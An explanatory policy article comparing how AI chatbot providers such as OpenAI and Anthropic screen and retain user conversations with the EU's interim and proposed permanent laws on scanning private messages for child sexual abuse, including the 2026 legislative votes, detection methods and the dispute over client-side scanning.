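# Monitoring of AI conversations by providers, compared with European proposals to scan private messages

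## Who can read a private message and who can read a chat with an AI

Companies that carry private messages and companies that run AI chatbots both search what their users write for signs of crime, but under very different rules. In the European Union, a temporary law called the interim regulation allows but does not require messaging and webmail companies to scan unencrypted messages for child sexual abuse until 3 April 2028. The EU has been negotiating a permanent law, the CSA Regulation, which critics call "Chat Control", since May 2022. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (anoni.net, 2026), the negotiators have provisionally left end-to-end encrypted messages out of the permanent law. They still disagree over how far voluntary scanning may go, and they meet again on 8 December 2026.

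No comparable law covers AI companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, screen conversations under their own usage policies. Some of their staff and contractors can read some of those conversations, and the companies report some users to the police.

Much of the comparison depends on who holds the text in readable form at each moment. Suppose someone whose brother has wrecked a borrowed car types "I could kill my brother for this". The sentence is harmless but looks bad out of context, and what happens to it depends on where the writer types it.

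### On an end-to-end encrypted messenger

If the writer sends the sentence to a sister over WhatsApp, the app scrambles it on the writer's phone, using keys that only the two phones hold. WhatsApp's servers pass the scrambled version to the sister's phone, which unscrambles it. This is called end-to-end encryption, and it means that only the sender and recipient can read the message. Readable copies stay on the two phones for as long as their owners keep them. Under WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company deletes its scrambled copy on delivery, or after 30 days if it cannot deliver the message.

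A court order served on WhatsApp cannot produce the text of a private message, though it may produce facts about the message. WhatsApp keeps no general log of who writes to whom, but it can see who particular accounts write to once it has identified a problem, and it sometimes receives legal orders for that information. Signal, a rival messenger, holds less. Signal (2026) published its response to a US grand jury subpoena for the dates when the accounts linked to 37 phone numbers were created and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account, and for 24 others Signal had nothing from the period the subpoena covered. It handed over the two dates for the remaining six.

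Other people can still get the text from either phone. The sister can take a screenshot or report the message to WhatsApp, which then receives a copy. Police who unlock either phone can read it. If either of them backs up chats to Apple's or Google's cloud, that company receives the messages too. WhatsApp (2021) introduced end-to-end encryption for backups, but it is optional, and many people may never have opened the setting.

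Users also have to trust that the app works as its maker describes. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *US Has Investigated Claims WhatsApp Chats Aren't Private* reported that US Commerce Department agents had been examining allegations by former contractors of Meta, WhatsApp's owner, that they and some Meta staff had "unfettered" access to messages. Meta denies that anyone outside a chat can read it. A lawsuit made similar allegations. Cryptography Engineering's *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* points out that, if true, they would amount to a corporate cover-up on a rare scale, because WhatsApp has described its encryption so plainly.

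### On webmail or an unencrypted messenger

Gmail also encrypts the sentence, but to protect it from outsiders. According to Google's *How Gmail protects your privacy & keeps you in control*, the company encrypts mail "in transit and at rest" and stores it in its own data centres. A thief who taps the line or steals a disk can't read the mail, but Google holds the keys and processes mail for features such as Smart Reply, which suggests answers. The provider therefore has a readable copy, as do the sender and the recipient, and the message normally stays in both mailboxes until their owners delete it.

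Some social networks handle direct messages in the same way. A TikTok spokesperson told Gioino (2026, *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*) that only trained personnel with a demonstrated need can open messages, for example in a safety investigation. TikTok presents the lack of end-to-end encryption as a safety feature that deters people from sharing illegal material. Instagram used to offer end-to-end encrypted chats as an option but withdrew them on 8 May 2026 (CADE, *Instagram ended support for encrypted chats in May 2026*). If a user had turned the option on, Meta could not have read the remark about the brother in April but could have done so in June.

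Governments can compel a provider to hand over messages it can read. In the United States, Google must disclose the content of emails in response to a search warrant, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can also cover stored Gmail messages. A National Security Letter, which does not require a judge's approval, can be used to obtain only limited subscriber information.

The law limits what a messaging company may search for, even if the company can read every message. The interim regulation, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), permits scanning only for child sexual abuse. It does not permit a company to look for threats against a brother, for example.

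### In a conversation with a chatbot

When someone types a message into ChatGPT, it travels over an encrypted connection to OpenAI's servers, where a model processes the readable text and writes a reply. Unlike a private message, it isn't addressed to another person. OpenAI stores the message and the reply together as a conversation log. An ordinary chatbot needs readable text on the provider's side, although a few services now use special hardware to prevent the operator from reading it.

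OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations much longer than WhatsApp keeps messages on its servers. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved chats in personal accounts stay until the user deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already stripped them of identifying details or must keep them for security or legal reasons. It may also keep a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

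Anthropic also removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless its automated systems have flagged them as violating the usage policy. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and the scores the systems gave them for up to seven years. A harmless chat flagged by mistake could be kept for just as long.

OpenAI lets a limited number of employees and outside contractors open user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user or fix a fault, handle legal matters, and improve its models unless the user has opted out. It logs each access. The interim regulation includes no purpose like model improvement, and lets a messaging company process messages only to deal with child sexual abuse.

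Governments can also demand the log. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US authorities need a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats, but only a subpoena for other account data. An Irish subsidiary serves people in the European Economic Area and requires an order authorised by a judge under Irish law. Police elsewhere in Europe normally have to send requests through Ireland using mutual legal assistance. Both companies may disclose data without an order if they believe this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. They notify the user before complying with a government demand, unless the law forbids it or the case is exceptional, such as an emergency.

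Government requests for user content are still few for a service of ChatGPT's size, but they are growing. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 between January and June 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. Parties to private lawsuits can also seek chats by subpoena, and OpenAI (2026) publishes separate instructions for doing so.

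Two of these routes can run through WhatsApp, which offers Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, alongside ordinary chats. Meta cannot read what the writer sends to the sister, but it receives whatever the writer or anyone else in a group chat sends to Meta AI.

### How providers search what they can read

Hash matching finds copies of known abuse images. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of online abuse, keep lists of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of images that people have confirmed as abuse. When a user uploads a photo, software computes its hash and compares it with the list. A match means the photo is identical or very similar to a listed one. The children's charity Terre des Hommes explains that nobody can rebuild an image from its hash, and that the method does not recognise faces or objects.

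Hash matching works well for old material that keeps circulating. Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, wrote that about 90 per cent of the imagery Google reported matched known material. But hash matching cannot find new photos, and it is no use for conversation, because people rarely repeat one another word for word.

Providers use classifiers to detect new abuse images. Engineers train a model on confirmed abuse images and harmless ones so that it can estimate how likely an unfamiliar picture is to show abuse. Pictures that score above a chosen threshold go to a person. Google has staff review all newly identified material before it acts, and the interim regulation requires human confirmation before a provider reports new material or suspected grooming (an adult's approach to a child online with the aim of sexual abuse). Unlike a list of known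 images, a classifier can find abuse that is happening now, but it also has to classify images that people find hard to judge. *Chat control decoded*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, gives the example of a family photo of a child on a beach. It adds that a wrong estimate of a teenager's age can cause a lawful exchange between young people to be flagged as suspected abuse.

Text is harder still, because the meaning of a message depends on what came before it and on who is writing to whom. The interim regulation also restricts tools that scan text to detecting patterns that point to possible abuse, and requires that they be unable "to deduce the substance of the content of the communications". For grooming, the permitted clues include a difference in age and the likely involvement of a child. Such a classifier may detect an adult who contacts a child in a familiar pattern, but it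 will miss one who avoids the pattern, and it makes more mistakes than hash matching does.

Chatbot companies can go further and have a language model review the conversation. Typically, a small classifier scores every exchange. When a score is high, a language model receives the conversation and a written policy, and judges whether the conversation breaks the policy. A human reviewer then reads what the model passes on and decides whether to do nothing, warn the user, close the account, or report the user to the police or another authority. OpenAI's help page on data use lists the reasons people may access a user's chat but does not describe how the company selects chats for review. Anthropic confirms in its retention rules that its automated systems flag and score conversations.

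A word filter flags "kill", whereas a language model can use the previous twenty messages to recognize that the conversation is about a car. The company can also change what the model looks for by rewriting the policy, without training a new classifier, and the policy can cover violence, fraud or self-harm as easily as child abuse. To apply the policy, however, the model has to work out the substance of the conversation, which the interim regulation forbids text-scanning tools from doing with private messages. The model and the reviewer also have only the log, so if the writer had described a plan instead of a grievance, they could not tell whether it was real or a scene for a novel.

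All these methods need readable content, which the provider doesn't have when messages are end-to-end encrypted. The proposed workaround is client-side scanning, which checks a message on the user's own device before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it. Supporters can say that the message still travels encrypted. Critics object that encryption no longer keeps the content between sender and recipient if software on the phone can inspect it and report what it finds. bidt adds that outside attackers could also use the point of access, that phones may lack the storage, and that determined offenders could evade the check more easily than ordinary users. It also cites a leaked Commission discussion paper that compared several techniques for encrypted services and found none as effective, feasible and secure as scanning unencrypted messages. WhatsApp rejects client-side scanning outright.

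### The right to confidential communications

European law generally allows only the participants to read a private message. Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects everyone's private and family life, home and communications. Article 5(1) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users of a communications service from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting their communications without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. The rule has covered messaging apps and webmail since December 2020. Whether it also covers chatbots is a separate legal question.

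The Charter allows restrictions on this right only if they have a basis in law, leave its essence intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. In the interim regulation, the European Parliament and Council accept that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users of a service, not only those it flags. They also note that abused children themselves depend on confidentiality when they turn to a trusted adult or a lawyer.

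To change such a rule, the European Commission proposes a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must then both adopt the same text. They usually settle the wording in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that includes the Commission.

The lawmakers who wrote these rules had correspondence in mind, where a provider carries messages between people. A chatbot user writes to the provider's own system, so the company receives the text as the user's intended recipient. The question is whether a person who confides in a chatbot should have the same protection as a person who writes to a sister, or whether a company may monitor conversations with its own product more freely.

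## The temporary EU law that lets companies scan unencrypted messages

Companies searched private messages for child abuse images long before the EU had a law specifically about it. Until December 2020, the only EU rules on the practice came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers all personal data. The GDPR lets a company process data without consent if it has another accepted reason, so scanning could be legal without users' consent.

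Until 21 December 2020, the ePrivacy Directive, with its rule against intercepting communications, applied to telephone companies and other traditional carriers. A reform of telecoms law then extended it to "number-independent interpersonal communications services", such as webmail, messaging apps and internet calls, which carry messages between people without using the public telephone numbering system. Google and Meta therefore owed their users the same confidentiality as a phone company owes its callers.

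The directive has no exception for child sexual abuse. Each member state may create one by national law, but not all have. The European Parliament and Council concluded that without such a law, providers "can no longer rely on" the GDPR to scan messages voluntarily. They also rejected the argument that a company may scan merely because it did so before the rules changed.

The European Commission anticipated the problem and proposed a temporary exemption on 10 September 2020. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Applicability of the derogation from ePrivacy Directive*, Parliament and Council adopted it only on 14 July 2021, and it took effect on 2 August, so scanning went without an exemption for more than seven months. The exemption, Regulation 2021/1232, was meant to last only until a permanent law replaced it. It was originally due to expire on 3 August 2024, but lawmakers later extended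 it to 3 April 2026, according to the Commission's proposal for a further extension. The permanent law was still not ready by then, and lawmakers failed to agree on another extension before the deadline.

### What the 2026 text allows

The current version, Regulation 2026/1881, has been in force since 31 July 2026. Its central provision, Article 3, suspends two rules of the ePrivacy Directive, one protecting the content of messages and the other protecting traffic data (records of who wrote to whom and when). The suspension applies only to scanning that meets a long list of conditions. Other scanning is still subject to the ordinary prohibition.

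Lifting the prohibition does not by itself make scanning lawful, because the GDPR still requires a legal ground for any processing of personal data. Parliament and Council state that the temporary regulation does not provide one. Each company has to choose its own ground, name it in a yearly report, and defend it if a user complains or a data protection authority objects. A company that scans voluntarily cannot rely on a legal duty to scan, which would otherwise be an obvious ground.

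The lawmakers describe voluntary scanning as an interference with the rights of all users, which also affects how long the law can last. The Charter's conditions for limiting a right apply even if a private company scans messages without an order from an authority. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, specifically describe permanent, "general and indiscriminate" monitoring of everyone's communications as an interference with confidentiality. That helps explain why Parliament and Council call the exemption "temporary and strictly limited" and gave it an end date.

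Under Articles 1 and 2, the exemption covers abuse images and videos, live sexual performances by children, and grooming, all as defined in a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. It does not cover audio, so a company may not use it to scan voice calls or voice messages. It also leaves out any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Read literally, this wording excludes client-side scanning, because "will be" rules out checking a message on the sender's phone before the app encrypts it, and "has been" rules out checking it on the recipient's phone afterwards. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) describes WhatsApp and Signal as exempt, which is easy to misread as meaning that other services must scan. Scanning is voluntary, and the regulation does not give WhatsApp and Signal permission to scan encrypted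 messages.

If a webmail company's software matches an attached photo to a listed image of abuse, the company may report the match without anyone there looking at the photo. Only new images and suspected grooming need human confirmation first. Scanning is voluntary, but a company that scans under the exemption must report any reasoned and verified suspicion without delay to the police or to an organisation such as NCMEC.

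The main limit on scanning text is a ban on tools that can work out the substance of a conversation. The law does not ban AI as such, since its recitals name classifiers and artificial intelligence as possible tools for analysing text or traffic data. Companies that look for grooming, or that introduce new technology for finding abuse images, must show their data protection authority how they have followed any written advice it gave. The law leaves the authorities to decide when a tool that recognises patterns of grooming breaks the ban.

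The company may keep flagged content and the related data only for set purposes, such as reporting the case, blocking the account, answering police requests or letting the user appeal. It must delete the data once those purposes no longer require it, and after 12 months at the latest. If the scan finds nothing suspicious, the company must delete the data immediately.

Users can complain to the company, turn to a data protection authority, or go to court, but they may not know they have reason to. The company must tell its users in general terms that it scans messages and may pass data to the police. If it removes a user's content or blocks or suspends their account, it must also tell them how to appeal. The regulation does not separately require the company to tell users when it reports them to the police, so someone whose account stays open might learn of a mistaken report only from the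 police, or never.

The regulation also does not override national rules on professional secrecy, for example between lawyers and clients or between journalists and sources. But it does not set out a way for software to recognise such messages before scanning them.

Before scanning starts, a company has to assess the risks to users' data and consult the data protection authority about each technology. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), however, companies that were already using a tool before 31 July 2026 have until 1 April 2027 to finish the consultation, provided they started it before 1 September 2026 and cooperate with the authority.

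The first company reports are due by 1 February 2027 and must give the volume of data processed, the number of cases found, complaints and their outcomes, and the error rate of each technology. The Commission relied on similar reports to evaluate the 2021 law. Member states must publish their own figures by 1 August 2027, including how many children the scanning helped to identify and how many offenders the courts convicted. The Commission has until 1 February 2028 to assess whether the exemption is proportionate. The exemption expires two months later, so lawmakers will have very little time to use the assessment.

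### How the exemption lapsed and came back

On 19 December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 2021 law by two years. The member states' ambassadors approved the proposal on 28 January 2026 without substantial changes, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States approve extension of derogation from ePrivacy directive*.

Parliament was also willing to extend the law, but in a much narrower form. On 11 March it voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for an extension until 3 August 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, members wanted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages and to stop companies from scanning traffic data alongside content. Under their version, companies could search only for images already identified as abuse, or flagged as possible abuse by a user or a recognised organisation. They could search only the messages of people or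 groups that a judicial authority had identified as reasonably suspected of a link to such material.

Parliament's last condition would have required a judicial authority to identify suspects before companies could scan their messages. The 2021 exemption let companies scan everyone's unencrypted messages to find suspects. Birgit Sippel, the German Social Democrat who led Parliament's work on the file, argued that a narrower law would "withstand judicial scrutiny". The Council wanted to keep the existing scope, and the talks collapsed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026).

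The proposed extension still went back to the full Parliament. Four European commissioners wrote to members on 25 March to warn that children would be vulnerable without the law, and the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) tried to restart negotiations. On 26 March members rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Despite a last-ditch attempt by EPP group, European Parliament rejects extension*. The exemption expired on 3 April.

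The Council then revived it. On 2 July it adopted its own position, which would have restored the exemption, and sent it to Parliament for a second reading. At that stage, Parliament can reject or amend the Council's text only with an absolute majority of all its members, which was 360 votes, so abstentions and absences favour the Council. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, a report for the German digital rights outlet netzpolitik.org, called the procedure unprecedented and attributed the push for it to Parliament's president.

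On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 voted to keep it, with 17 abstentions. Rejection fell 46 votes short of the 360 needed, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). Members did reach the threshold for an amendment that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. A second vote, on whether to reject the amended text, failed by 276 to 286, with 30 abstentions. The encryption amendment may have won over some opponents. The final law omits the judicial authority and the limit to known or flagged images, both of which Parliament had wanted in March.

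The governments accepted the amended text in a written vote that closed on 23 July. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026) records that Hungary voted against and Belgium abstained. France voted in favour but complained that the encryption exclusion was "very broad" and came before a Commission expert group on encryption had reported. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) explains that accepting the exclusion in a temporary law does not commit the Council to it in the permanent one. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 28 July and took effect three days later, almost four months after the old one had expired.

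### Scanning without the exemption

On 4 April, the day after the exemption expired, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning voluntarily. Manaud reports in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* that they blamed the EU for an "irresponsible failure" to give them legal certainty. LinkedIn and TikTok had joined the four companies in an appeal to lawmakers in March but did not join the April announcement, which doesn't show that either stopped scanning.

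Critics complained that the companies were now searching private messages without a legal basis, and the lawmakers' reasoning supports them. If messaging companies have been unable to rely on the GDPR since December 2020, they need a national law that permits scanning now that the exemption has expired. The four companies understated the problem by describing it as a lack of legal certainty.

Supporters of scanning disagreed about whether it was illegal during the lapse. The EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* describes platforms as "legally barred" from flagging abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down, argues in *EU Failure on Child Safety* that without the exemption the law does not explicitly prohibit detection but leaves companies unsure whether they may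 do it. The IWF is right in the narrow sense that the ePrivacy Directive does not mention abuse images, but the directive's rule against interception is general and doesn't need to mention them.

When reporters asked the Commission on 7 April whether the companies were acting legally, it declined to comment. It called proactive scanning the only way to find out about the abuse, but added that child protection "should not be subject to autonomous business decisions by companies". The interim regulation, however, lets each company decide whether to scan. The new regulation contains no provision that retroactively legalises scanning during the lapse.

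### What happened to the number of reports

Police and child-protection groups had predicted serious damage. Catherine de Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, warned on 26 March of "a serious reduction" in CyberTips, the reports that companies file with NCMEC and NCMEC passes on to police. Manaud, in *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*, adds that Europol processed 1.1 million CyberTips for 24 European countries in 2025. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of more than 80 children's rights organisations, called the consequences "immediate and severe". The BDK, a German detectives' union, also expected a gap in investigations, although it firmly opposes compulsory scanning.

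NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) says that reports for EU countries fell by about 58 per cent during the earlier legal gap, from December 2020 until the first exemption. The IWF gives the same percentage for a period of 18 weeks. The drop shows that legal uncertainty can cut reporting sharply, but it is a poor guide to 2026, when four of the largest companies publicly promised to continue scanning.

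The evidence since April is limited, and most of it comes from Germany. Meister reported on 25 June that the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, was still receiving more than 10,000 tips a month, and concluded that the lapse had changed nothing. According to osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*, however, BKA president Holger Münch told the press that reports from NCMEC had fallen noticeably since the exemption ended, but gave no figure. He warned that police could not make up for the loss if the decline continued.

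Both accounts could be accurate. The German interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child abuse jointly reported 205,728 NCMEC tips in 2024, or about 17,000 a month (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). If Meister's figure counts the same thing, "more than 10,000" could mean anything from no change to a fall of about two-fifths. It shows that reporting continued, but not that it stayed at the same level. Without a number from Münch, nobody can check how large the decrease he described was.

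The EPP claimed that authorities missed as many as 55,000 reports of child abuse every day during the lapse, or about 20 million a year. Europol's 1.1 million CyberTips for 2025 come to roughly 3,000 a day, so the EPP's figure is about 18 times as high. Reports from countries outside Europol's count are very unlikely to account for the difference. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the four companies' promise to continue scanning.

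A better test would compare NCMEC's reports for EU countries from April to July 2026 with the same months of 2025. NCMEC does not appear to have published those numbers yet; it did not release its data for the second half of 2025 until May 2026. A fall in reports could still have other causes, such as Instagram's changes to its encryption in May or a company adjusting its software.

People would still disagree about what a fall in reports meant. The IWF argues that the abuse continues even when reports fall, so less of it is detected and there are fewer chances to find the victims. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, doubts that the number of reports measures protection at all. He told the news agency AFP, as reported in B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026), that mass surveillance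 by big tech companies gives a false sense of security and that children need targeted police work instead. The number of reports cannot settle this disagreement. The figures on identified children and convicted offenders that member states must provide by August 2027 would be better evidence, if governments can trace those results to the scanning.

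## The proposed permanent EU law and the dispute over whom to scan

On 11 May 2022 the Commission proposed the CSA Regulation, the permanent successor to the interim regulation. Its draft would let an authority order companies to search private messages, instead of leaving the decision to them, and a single order could cover every user of a service. Parliament and the Council have both rejected that plan. Parliament wants companies to search suspects' messages when a court orders it, while most governments in the Council want companies to remain free to search everyone's messages.

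### The Commission's 2022 design

Under the 2022 draft, a company that runs a messaging app popular with teenagers would first have to assess the risk that people use the app to share abuse images or groom children. It would then have to reduce that risk, for example by checking ages or making it harder for strangers to contact children, and report on both steps to a national Coordinating Authority.

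If the authority concluded that a significant risk remained, it could ask a court or an independent administrative authority for a detection order. The order could require the company to look for known material, new material, grooming or all three. It could last up to two years, or one year for grooming. The authorities had to keep the order as narrow as they could, for instance by limiting it to one feature of the app, but they did not need to suspect any particular user. If the risk came from private chats in general, the company would have to search everyone's private chats.

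The company would report what it found to a new agency, the EU Centre, which would also supply the hashes and other indicators used in the search. The Centre would discard manifestly unfounded reports and pass the rest to Europol and national police. Companies now send such reports to NCMEC, a clearing house in the United States.

The draft covered end-to-end encrypted services and let the company choose the technology. A company that could not read its users' messages would have had to drop the encryption or install client-side scanning to obey an order. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), a report for netzpolitik.org, therefore describes client-side scanning as part of the original plan.

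### How Parliament and the Council changed it

Parliament's position, settled in November 2023, kept compulsory detection orders but required grounds for suspicion. According to a negotiating note by the Council of the EU (2026), only a court could issue an order, and only after the company's own measures had proved insufficient. The order could cover individual users or a specific group, such as the subscribers to one channel, if there were reasonable grounds to suspect them of even an indirect link to abuse material. It also had to be proportionate and could not endanger the security of communications.

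Parliament's 2023 text excluded grooming and all end-to-end encrypted messages from detection orders, but asked the Commission to reconsider grooming within three years. It also tasked the EU Centre with searching publicly accessible content for known abuse images. The text still allowed orders for new material, but Rudl reports that Parliament's negotiators in the current talks want to limit searches to known material.

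The Council needed two more years. Denmark, which held its six-month rotating presidency in late 2025, gave up on compulsory scanning. According to Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content, Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light*, Denmark had concluded that governments objected only to the duty to detect. Those governments worried about users' rights and cybersecurity, and some doubted that reliable technology existed.

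The Council adopted its mandate on 26 November 2025. It deleted every provision on detection orders and asked the Commission to assess within three years whether such orders were necessary and feasible. It also made voluntary scanning for known material, new material and grooming permanent. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) notes that the Council kept the duty to assess risks, the power to have illegal content removed or blocked, and the new EU agency.

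The mandate lists voluntary scanning among the steps a company can take to reduce risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objects that an activity is no longer voluntary once it is part of a formal duty. If a regulator finds an unencrypted service's other measures too weak, scanning may be the cheapest way to satisfy the regulator. EFF accepts that a court might still read the clause as making scanning genuinely optional.

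### What the negotiators have settled

The trilogue began on 9 December 2025, and the negotiators made quick progress on everything except scanning. After the fifth meeting, on 29 June 2026, *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026) reported that they had reached compromises on almost the whole text.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note from 22 June, lists the points of provisional agreement. The law would cover messaging over the internet but not ordinary telephone services, and would treat manuals on how to find, groom and abuse children as abuse material. The EU Centre could neither keep nor forward manifestly unfounded reports. A company that reported a user could not tell the user for six months. This protects investigations, but a user reported by mistake could not contest the report during that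 time.

Some lesser disputes remained open in June. The Council wants compulsory age checks on messaging services that pose a risk of grooming, while Parliament would make them optional. The two sides also disagreed about timing. The Council wants voluntary scanning to start as soon as the law enters into force, but would delay the rules on company reports and parts of the EU Centre's work by four years. Companies could then scan under the permanent law long before the EU Centre was ready to filter their reports.

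### The dispute over private messages

Cyprus, which held the presidency in the first half of 2026, tried to combine the two models. Companies could search private content voluntarily but would have to notify the EU Centre, and national authorities could suspend a search. Authorities could also order searches aimed at specific users. The Cypriot draft avoided the word "suspects" so as not to interfere with criminal law. Parliament remained "very critical" of voluntary searches of private content, even for known images.

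Ireland took over in July and proposed "search plans". According to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026), a company would apparently use such a plan to describe its technology and its safeguards against errors. Searches would focus on parts of a service or, where possible, on individual users. That limit is broad, since "part of a service" could mean all direct messages. Germany's negotiators didn't know what the term meant and opposed it beforehand. At the sixth trilogue, on 29 September, the two sides agreed only on the EU Centre.

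Governments also insist that the permanent law must lead to at least as many discoveries of abuse as voluntary scanning does now. Searches limited to suspects would probably fail that condition. According to Alexandersson's summary of the Council's note on the September meeting, written for the Swedish campaign group Femte juli (*Chat Control 2*, 2026), the Irish presidency had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed any order that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

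A diplomatic cable that Germany's mission in Brussels sent on 18 November gives the clearest account of where governments stand. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, at least nine want to let companies search for known material, new material and grooming. Several others support searches for known and new material, and some want known material only. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. The Irish presidency told the governments that Parliament wanted to limit searches to specific users and known material, with approval in advance. Rudl adds that a judge would have to give the approval.

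The gap may be slightly narrower, since a Council record from July suggests that Parliament could accept a mix of detection orders and voluntary searches, provided they target specific people and include safeguards. But voluntary searches of a few named people would not satisfy most governments.

Ireland has also considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish conservative and Parliament's lead negotiator, had reached compromises with the Council, but the other political groups' negotiators would not support them. According to Rudl, the cable describes an Irish plan to bring in the groups' leaders instead, though Ireland denied having contacted them. The Commission complained in the same cable that the negotiators were extremely unyielding. A year earlier, TechRadar's *Chat Control* (2025) had reported that Magnus Brunner, the commissioner in charge, supported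 Parliament's position on targeted scanning.

### Encryption and the leaked Irish text

Until late November, encryption seemed to be the only part of the scanning dispute that the negotiators had settled. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reported on 12 June that they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the law. According to the Council's note of 22 June, however, the law covers encrypted communications, though nothing in it may weaken security measures or oblige a company to decrypt messages or create access to them.

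The two accounts may describe different parts of the text, since WhatsApp could have a duty to assess risks without a duty to scan. But they have different consequences for voluntary scanning. If the law only rules out compulsion, a company could still choose to check messages on its users' phones, whereas if it excludes encrypted messages from scanning, a company cannot use it as permission to scan them. The interim regulation's exclusion of encrypted messages rules out such voluntary checks.

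On 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a leaked Irish proposal that would remove the explicit exclusion from the rules on voluntary scanning. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) reports that the Deutscher Anwaltverein, a German lawyers' association, fears this could open the way to client-side scanning. That reading is plausible, because without the exclusion a messenger that checked photos before encrypting them could claim the same permission as a webmail provider.

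Client-side scanning would still be the company's choice, and WhatsApp has ruled it out. Other companies might decide differently. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on iPhones before they were uploaded to its cloud service, but dropped it in 2022 after heavy criticism. EFF had already asked lawmakers to state outright that client-side scanning is incompatible with encryption, because a promise to "allow encryption" could leave room for it.

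Ireland hoped to get a new mandate when the member states' ambassadors met on 2 December. Reuter's report from that day gives no result, and none appears to have become public by 6 December.

*Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026) lists four possible results of the trilogue on 8 December: voluntary scanning, compulsory scanning, court-approved targeted orders, or voluntary scanning combined with targeted orders. According to Reuter, the negotiators are now discussing the last option. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft calls that combination ridiculous, because Parliament would get its targeted searches but the mass scanning it objects to would remain.

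The talks could also fail. An unnamed source told Alexandersson that Lithuania, which takes over the presidency in January, does not intend to spend energy on the proposal. The same source said that governments were discussing whether to abandon the permanent law if they could make the interim rules permanent instead. Without a deal, the interim regulation still applies until April 2028.

### The case for searching everyone's messages

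A child abused by a relative at home may be too young or too frightened to tell anyone. Sometimes the first outside evidence is a picture the abuser sends to someone else. If the service provider detects it, police can trace the account and find the child. In its June note, the Council credits voluntary scanning with "a valuable role" in identifying and rescuing victims.

Child-protection groups and police therefore have a strong objection to Parliament's model, which would require suspicion before a search, because police often identify a suspect through the search itself. Once they have a suspect, they may not need a detection order, since they can already request the suspect's data from the provider and examine it themselves. Meister's leaked minutes record that governments had considerable doubts about targeted orders for this reason.

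Parliament's text addresses part of the objection. User reports and the EU Centre's searches of public content could identify suspects, and an order covering a whole channel could lead police to members they did not know about. But Parliament's text would do little about an unsuspected abuser who sends pictures privately to one other person.

Another argument for including new material and grooming is that detecting them could help find children in time. Known images record abuse that someone has already discovered. Sharing them still harms the victims, and the people who share them may be abusing other children, but a child who is being abused today is more likely to appear in a new image. Detecting grooming might prevent the abuse altogether. In December 2025, Eurochild quoted a coalition of children's rights groups asking for a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including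 grooming. This request goes beyond hash matching, which the IWF defends as effective, already in use and protective of privacy.

Supporters have better evidence of the scale of the problem than of what scanning private messages achieves. Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* reports that hotlines around the world processed nearly 2.5 million suspected images in a year. In the November cable, Spain's representative said Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Neither number measures how many children police found because a company scanned private messages, and there appears to be no reliable EU-wide count. Parliament's model would probably miss some victims, but nobody can say how many.

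### What security researchers object to

Many security researchers oppose client-side scanning even as a tool against child abuse. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), a group of well-known cryptographers and security researchers argued that it amounts in practice to bulk interception spread across every user's device. They worried, among other things, that a government could press the company to search for more than child abuse images by adding other images to the software's list, and that users could not easily check what the list contained.

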